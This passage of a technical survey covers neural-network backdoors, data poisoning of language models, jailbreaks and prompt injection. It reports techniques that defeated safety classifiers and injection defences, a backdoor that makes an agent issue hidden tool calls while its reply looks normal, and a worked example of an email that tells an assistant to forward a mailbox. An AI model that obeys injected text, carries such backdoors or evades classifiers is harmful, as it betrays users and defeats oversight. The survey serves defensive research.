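All these guarantees rest on unproved assumptions, which AI systems have begun to test. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A supplier could use another scheme. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which contains a new quantum attack. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the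 attack is no immediate threat and that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. *KI und Kryptografie* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the attack exploits extra structure in the lattices that encryption standards use. The Fourier backdoor relies on an assumption about lattices in general, so the attack does not directly affect it. Breaking that assumption would help auditors, because the proof that they cannot detect this backdoor would fail.

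### What a verifier can still establish

Suppose the bank's classifier has a signature backdoor, and the bank uses a complete verifier to check whether the classifier is locally robust around one application. If the radius is large enough to include the triggered version, the property is false, so a sound verifier will not prove it. To refute it, the verifier must find a counterexample. If the original network has no adversarial examples nearby, every counterexample contains a valid signature, so finding one requires forging a signature. The verifier could do this in principle but would run out of time in practice. Katz and colleagues had shown that some networks are extremely hard to verify, and a supplier who plants this backdoor builds such a network deliberately.

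White-box undetectability has a stronger consequence, which is that no efficient, sound verifier can certify even perfectly robust networks if their training method has such a backdoor. A dishonest supplier could use the backdoor to produce networks that look the same as the honest ones but have an adversarial example near every input. A sound verifier could not certify these networks, so if it certified the honest ones, anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two apart, and the backdoor would not be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness.

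This applies only to training methods for which such a backdoor exists, and it can be turned round. Verifiers do certify many predictions of networks trained for the purpose. No trigger within the certified radius can change those predictions, whoever trained the network and whatever secrets they kept. (This assumes that the verifier is correct and that the deployed network computes what the verifier analysed.)

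A bank could therefore reject any network that its supplier cannot get certified. It could also run the verifier on every application and send the uncertified ones to a person. If an application is certified, any change the applicant made that was smaller than the certified radius did not affect the decision, as with the altered cheque. The bank would still be exposed to larger triggers.

Ordinary testing gives much less protection. In a simplified version of the signature construction, the trigger is a secret code of n bits, which any given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 128, testing a billion applications per second for a century would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of finding a match. High accuracy on tested inputs is therefore no evidence that such a trigger is absent.

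Verification researchers have also tried to prove that a network has no backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines statistical sampling with abstract interpretation to show that no trigger works more often than a chosen rate. The method succeeded for most of the clean MNIST networks tested. But the user has to limit in advance which triggers the proof covers, for example by size, and a supplier who knows the limit can choose a trigger outside it.

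The trigger may be outside the input. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models in which the hardware acts as the trigger. Arithmetic precision can have the same role. One of the digit classifiers that Szász and colleagues used to deceive verifiers was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit arithmetic. Testing works better than proof against this classifier, because the bank would notice an accuracy of 0.11% as soon as it ran the network on its own machines.

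### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could try to disrupt a backdoor without detecting it, by training the delivered network a little further, but the supplier can prevent this. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent cannot change. If the bank noticed that its training had no effect, it would at least have grounds for suspicion.

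They also considered averaging the network's output over noisy copies of each application, much as randomised smoothing does. This neutralises small triggers even if the network is malicious, but a supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add can prepare a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a second weakness. A supplier who wants to favour one applicant can corrupt the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that person's application. The average is then wrong too, but overall accuracy barely changes.

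Their alternative is also to remove backdoors without looking for them, which they compare to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), on numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The supplier's network g agrees with f on 90% of inputs but may be wrong on any input x that the supplier cares about. To find f(x), the bank picks a random number r and computes:

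**g(x + r) − g(r)**

Both x + r and r are equally likely to be any number, so each has at most a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the result is correct at least 80% of the time. If the bank repeats this with 25 independent values of r and takes the majority, the chance of an error is below one in 2,000. The supplier cannot corrupt the inputs the bank will use, because they are random and can be far from x. Smoothing lacks this protection because it only uses inputs near x.

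The 2024 paper proves versions of this for correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or make assumptions about the network that it cannot check, but it needs to know what form the correct answers take. For a digit classifier this brings back the specification problem, since nobody knows a formula for which images look like a 7. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real systems.

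The bank could instead secure the training process. A supplier can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant the Fourier backdoor. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, which makes them truly random if at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only a bank that knows how it wants the network trained, and many customers pay a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

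### Backdoors in language models

Proof that the network was trained honestly would not rule out a backdoor if the training data were poisoned, because following the training procedure honestly would then install one. Language models are trained on huge amounts of public web text, so the attacker could be anyone who can publish on the web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest poisoning experiments up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For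 the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues' results contradict this for the model sizes they tested, but applying the figure of 250 to much larger models is an extrapolation. Making a model produce gibberish is also a fairly harmless goal. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In a third experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

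A backdoor's effect can be harder to notice in an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent issue a hidden tool call while its reply to the user looks the same with or without the trigger.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker than a supplier who controls the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use labelled examples alone to install a trigger rule that is as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic key. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

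Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule with a secret key. With the kind that was easier to recover, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. With the other, which was as hard to recover as a standard problem in lattice cryptography is to solve, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. These might come from red teaming or from an incident after deployment, but an attacker can make such inputs very rare.

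Researchers have made progress on finding triggers without such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), an auditing method applied to a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model produced phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but they gave an auditor a good clue because the real trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment".

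A clue of this kind can be enough to start a repair. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a way to remove a backdoor by editing the weights, but the method works only if someone has already identified the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This is closer to Goldwasser and colleagues' aim, though it lacks a proof.

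These results mostly concern backdoors learned in training, and they are weaker evidence about a supplier who writes the weights directly. *Backdoor Channels* describes how a supplier can build a cryptographic check into a language model's weights. No efficient auditor can trigger the resulting backdoor, even with full access to the model, although an auditor might notice the check.

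## Language-model defences tested by adaptive attackers

Most people who attack a language model did not train it, cannot change its training data, and can only send it text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer meant it to refuse, such as explain how to make a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while it works for the user. The attacker might instruct the model to send the user's private messages to a stranger.

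### How text differs from pixels

Researchers who study altered images usually require the attacker to stay close to the original image. Because a jailbreak has no original to stay close to, the user can write at any length, in any language or cipher, and can change approach over many messages.

An injection can also take almost any form, and language models are bad at telling who wrote the text they are given. The software developer Simon Willison describes research from 2026 in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that a passage's style affects how a model treats it more than the markers showing its source do. When they reworded attack texts to remove the expected style but kept the meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

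Harm has no formal definition either. Anyone can check that a classifier has mislabelled a 7 as a 1. Whether an answer would help someone build a weapon depends on how detailed and accurate it is, and on what is already public. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The government believed someone had jailbroken Fable 5. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, the model had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The testers then turned its output into scripts by hand. Anthropic and Moussouris agreed on what the model had done but not on whether it was harmful, since Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak and Moussouris thought the model was working as intended.

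Prompt injections are easier to score, because a test can check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.

Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images, where gradient descent works better against classifiers than any person. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't change by a small amount, and a slight rewording can have large and unpredictable effects. The best-known gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of only 20 tokens.

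### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations applied the adaptive-attack rule from image research to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they re-tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They objected that designers usually tested such defences against a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack that used little compute, which they considered worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

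They defined three levels of access, in which the attacker sees everything inside the model, only its output probabilities, or only the text it produces. At every level they assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break.

All their attacks repeat one loop, which proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose better ones. They used four families:

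- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable on text and used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A second language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for those that score well. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, much as Xu and colleagues' program mutated PDFs. The limit was 800 queries per case.
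- **People.** Contestants wrote attacks by hand.

The table shows the results of the strongest automated attack reported for each defence. The defended model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four detectors.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
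| RPO | adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | a separate classifier looks for injections | 90% |
| PromptGuard | same | 94% |
| Model Armor | same | 90% |
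| PIGuard | same | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% |
| MELON | runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table is not a ranking. The injection tests with software tools used only 80 cases.

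Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so detectors missed them. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Even without catching them, Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four detectors, but few companies would accept such a large drop in completed tasks.

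MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing the substitute request it uses in the second run. The search attack, given no information about the defence, succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. When it was given a full description, it soon produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence against fixed lists. The benchmark's standard injection never worked on this model, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the standard injection would have reported a perfect score. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack than the other models. Depending on the defence, the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would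 raise these rates, but did not test this.

They left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because such defences would block the attack by design in most of the scenarios they tested.

### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Contestants typed an injection, watched what the model did, and tried again. According to Nasr and colleagues, they defeated every challenge. Both the contestants and the search attack attempted 29 of the scenarios. The contestants together succeeded in all of them, and the search attack in 69%.

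This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search attack ran once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. So the contest shows that a crowd finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it does not show that a typical skilled person is better than the search attack.

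The contestants succeeded without knowing which defences, if any, they faced, so they were not fully adaptive attackers as Athalye and colleagues define the term.

Often, only a very small share of individual attempts succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A company that could detect and ban repeat offenders might value that reduction, even though someone eventually got past the defence. But on five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, attempts succeeded more often with the defence than without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so these rates probably depend a lot on who tried which challenge and when.

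### Constitutional Classifiers and the first bug bounty

Anthropic tested its own defence through a bug bounty, in which it paid outsiders to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence, a pair of classifiers that guard a language model. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. A language model writes example conversations on each topic, other programs translate and disguise them, and the classifiers learn to tell permitted conversations from forbidden ones. One classifier reads the user's prompt, while the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

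The bounty was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for each report and paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

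An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail in an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports had qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six. In many of the best reports, contestants exploited the scoring by asking a harmless-sounding version of the question or by making the model write at such length that it mentioned many of the expected points. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The system let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered a stop.

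The prototype that withstood the attacks was too impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of artificial jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

Anthropic then let the public attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post, reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system over a week in February 2025. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

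The demo was easier to attack than a real service for two reasons. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a would-be poisoner could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

Willison was disappointed that the original bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues required universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. But the steps may not be independent, and an attacker could look elsewhere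 for the missing answers. A partial jailbreak could be enough for a task with only one or two difficult steps.

### Cheaper classifiers and the flaws found later

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new version, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Continued attacks exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that a classifier checking only the answer would classify as harmless.

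In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute it needs in two stages. In the table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight. Compute is shown relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

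| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version gets most of its savings from a linear probe, which multiplies values inside the language model by learned weights and adds them up. The model computes these values anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

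**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost at about 1%.

The reductions in computation are well established, but there is weaker evidence that the final version is more robust. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference from the two-stage system is also well within what chance could produce. Some attempts are more skilled than others, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

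Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Attackers also found none for the final version in 1,736 hours, but that result too could fail to hold outside the test.

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science, two attacks that disguised the questions and answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gives the public some protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

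Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It tests JBShield, another defence that inspects the model's activations, in this case for signs of harmful content and jailbreaking. JBShield still caught attacks aimed only at suppressing refusals, but it missed an attack designed to evade the detector. That attacker could optimise against the model's activations, which customers of a closed model cannot see.

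### Government testers and the latest models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks models before and after release. Every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

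In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A company's strongest result may therefore be a poor guide to topics it has protected less. More capable models were barely harder to jailbreak (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), and Davies attributed improved defences to engineering effort. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break.

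The attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's mid-2026 models Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested.

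Automatic judges can count failed attacks as successes or miss successful ones. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked successful attacks by hand. During Anthropic's public demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Companies also dispute the significance of outputs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim about Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general, public information.

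### What hours of failed attack show

As with image classifiers, resisting a fixed list of old attacks, even a long one, is weak evidence that a defence will resist new ones, and its designers may have trained on similar attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on about 600 prompt-injection scenarios, and the model resisted 71% on its own and 89% with extra safeguards. Willison objected that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker can keep looking for a scenario that works.

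Hours of attack by people who can see the results and change their approach are better evidence. They show that these people, with this access and these rewards, did not succeed in that time. The total number of hours can mislead, because a thousand beginners may learn less than one expert. In the first bounty, 4,720 hours of attack produced no universal jailbreak. In later tests of the previous generation, attackers found four, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. The first system's extreme caution explains some of this difference, but the later attackers also had more time to learn.

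Rewards also affect which attacks people look for. Anthropic's first bounty paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a more complete attack. Hours of attack effort are most useful for comparing successive systems attacked by similar experts, as at AISI. Converting them into a probability of misuse requires further assumptions about who will attack and how often.

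Like Athalye and colleagues before them, Nasr and colleagues reject tight limits on the attacker's computing power. They accept defences that, like cryptography, would take enormous computing power to break, but not ones that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day. The usual objection, that real attackers have limited time, money and patience, hardly matters for these defences, because the search attack typically needed 13 to 110 queries when it succeeded, depending on the model and defence. An ordinary user could send that many in an afternoon.

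The number of queries an attacker can make matters more for Constitutional Classifiers, where success took tens of hours and many blocked attempts. Anthropic can watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, so an attacker may lose the account before finding a jailbreak. Assuming unlimited queries would ignore this part of the defence, but assuming very few would also be wrong, since attackers can open new accounts, practise on similar models and share what works. A jailbreak that took one expert 30 hours to find could be used by thousands of people if the developer did not notice and repair the flaw. Nobody can monitor attackers who use a model with public weights, so a large query budget is the right assumption there.

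### Certificates for prompts

A proof would avoid the question of effort, but it needs a limit on what the attacker may change. Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, limited the number of tokens the attacker adds to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter h that labels prompts harmful or harmless. Suppose the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end. The system runs h on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if h labels any version harmful. Therefore:

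**if h labels P harmful, the system rejects P + s for every suffix s of at most d tokens**

The proof is short. One of the shortened versions is P itself, and h labels P harmful.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a 100-token request, the system needs 21 checks. If the 20 tokens can form a block anywhere in the prompt, it needs about 2,200. If they can be scattered, it needs more than 10²², which is impossible in practice. Extra checks also increase false alarms, because the system rejects a harmless prompt if h classifies any shortened version as harmful.

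The guarantee covers attacks that add tokens to a request h already recognises. Contestants in Anthropic's bounty mostly rephrased the request, invented a role for the model or split the question into harmless parts. Deleting tokens from such a prompt may not leave a request that h recognises, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The sentence-classifier benchmark in the verification competition is meant to cover rephrasing. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers made variants of sentences, some of them about medical advice, by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase them. The designers then converted the variants of each sentence into numbers and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier must prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, gives every point in the box the same label. The designers suggest that such a network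 could screen the inputs to a larger system.

α,β-CROWN settled every one of these problems within the limit of 20 seconds, so speed is no obstacle. The difficulty is that the box only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning. It contains points that match no sentence, so a counterexample may be one that nobody could type. It can also leave out paraphrases that the designers didn't generate, and an attacker is free to use those. The proof takes the conversion from words to numbers as given, and it does not cover the answer that the larger model then produces.

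## Proofs about the software around a language model

A developer can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the language model, and use ordinary software to limit the damage. A prompt injection usually does harm through an action, such as sending an email, and an ordinary program carries it out for the model. Programmers can specify what this program may do and prove that it does nothing else, even if they can prove very little about the model. Nasr and colleagues left designs of this kind out of their tests.

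### CaMeL: a plan the attacker cannot rewrite

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which divides an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026).

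Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the Project X budget to Maria, our accountant. Her address is in her last email." Someone has broken into Maria's account and sent an email from it, with a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model sees only the user's request, and writes a plan such as:

**message = Maria's last email**
**address = the quarantined model's answer to "What is Maria's address?", given message**
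**budget = the file "Project X budget"**
**send budget to address**

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan line by line. At the second line it passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The hidden instruction has no effect, because the plan has no step that forwards the mailbox and the quarantined model cannot add one.

The attacker can still influence the address. If the email gives the attacker's address as Maria's, the quarantined model will probably return it, and the last line would send the budget there. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Here it records that the address came from an email and that only the finance team may read the budget. Before each action it checks the labels against a policy, which in this company might be:

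**send a file only to someone who may already read it, or to an address the user typed**

The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the file.

None of this requires anyone to recognise the email as an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper on using CaMeL in companies, contrasts the design with running the assistant in a sandbox. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still make the assistant send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, taking into account where the data came from.

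### What the checks cost and what they miss

The company's policy can also block legitimate requests. If Maria is an outside accountant without access to the budget file, the interpreter will refuse a user's request to send it to her real address. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests assistants on everyday tasks while attackers try to inject instructions. But turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. Two of the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested reduced the number of completed tasks by a similar proportion, and most attacks still got past them.

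Some losses are hard to avoid because many useful tasks need untrusted data to affect an action. An assistant that pays a bill has to take the amount from the bill, which someone else wrote. A strict policy would stop the payment, while a lenient one would let a fraudulent bill through. As a compromise, the system could ask the user to approve each doubtful action, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought.

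Even with a good policy, CaMeL leaves several kinds of attack open:

- It treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.
- An injected email can make the quarantined model write a false summary. If the user reads the summary and acts on it, the interpreter has no forbidden action to block.
- The privileged model may misunderstand the request and send the wrong file to someone who is allowed to read it.

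Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step as well as by taking one, and CaMeL's labels miss some of these leaks. Programming-language researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. Information can also escape through the untracked software around the interpreter, which can rerun a blocked plan. An attacker who could trigger enough reruns might recover a secret piece by piece.

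These attacks target confidentiality, and CaMeL still blocks the simple injection that adds a step to the plan. But the attacks show that CaMeL's design did not amount to a proof. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves described formalising the system as a "crucial direction" for further work. Another obstacle, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, is that the plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions.

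### Information-flow control with a theorem behind it

The labels in CaMeL come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it, and an integrity label, which specifies whether it came from a trusted source. When a program combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every input. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carla may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

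Applying this rule directly to a language-model assistant makes the assistant nearly useless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send a private message to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, the attacker could influence everything the model writes, including its choice of recipient. A policy that blocks the attack by forbidding untrusted text from influencing the choice of recipient will also block the email to the manager.

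FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. It stores each untrusted email under a variable name and gives the model only the name. A quarantined model then writes the summary, which FIDES stores in the same way. The planning model can output a command to send the summary to the manager without taking any of its text as input. The summary is still untrusted, but the choice of recipient depends only on the user's request, so a policy can allow the email to be sent.

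This works less well when the right action depends on what the text contains. Costa and colleagues give the example "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", where an assistant can't choose its actions until it learns what the tasks are. FIDES can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may control that answer but can only choose between two values, whereas a free-text answer could contain new instructions. If the list is untrusted and each task could be anything, a fixed-format answer is not enough, and someone has to decide how far to trust the list.

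With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery made it 6.3% less useful than the basic assistant. FIDES therefore recovers some of the tasks that strict policies would otherwise prevent, and better models seem to help it recover more.

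Because the FIDES policy applies to the source of text and not its wording, a perfect score against a fixed set of injections is stronger evidence for FIDES than for a detector, where it would be weak. The remaining question, whether the software tracks every source correctly, can be settled by a proof. Costa and colleagues proved security properties of their design for only one form of assistant. FIDES also deliberately does not track secrets that a program reveals through its choice of steps.

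Garby and colleagues set out to prove the property for every assistant that a programmer, or a language model, could write. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which each value has a label and each operation passes the labels on. Their main theorem concerns noninterference. For integrity, it says roughly:

**if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, every trusted output has the same probability in both**

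The theorem refers to probabilities because language models generate text partly at random. It does not cover effects that untrusted data can have by preventing a run from finishing. A programmer can make an exception with a command that declares an untrusted value, such as the amount on a bill, to be trusted. An auditor can find every exception by searching for that command. A second theorem guarantees that these exceptions do not weaken the protection of confidential data.

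Garby and colleagues wrote both the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The interpreter they proved correct is the one that calls the language model, so the theorems describe the program that runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an assistant built this way was about as useful as CaMeL without its checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The two failures don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that labels are accurate but not that the policy forbids every harmful action.

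Other researchers have extended the approach to parts of an assistant that are harder to label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both language models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. Tracking influence inside a model brings back some of the uncertainty that CaMeL avoided, because nobody can calculate exactly how much one sentence affected a model's answer. The cautious alternative is to treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

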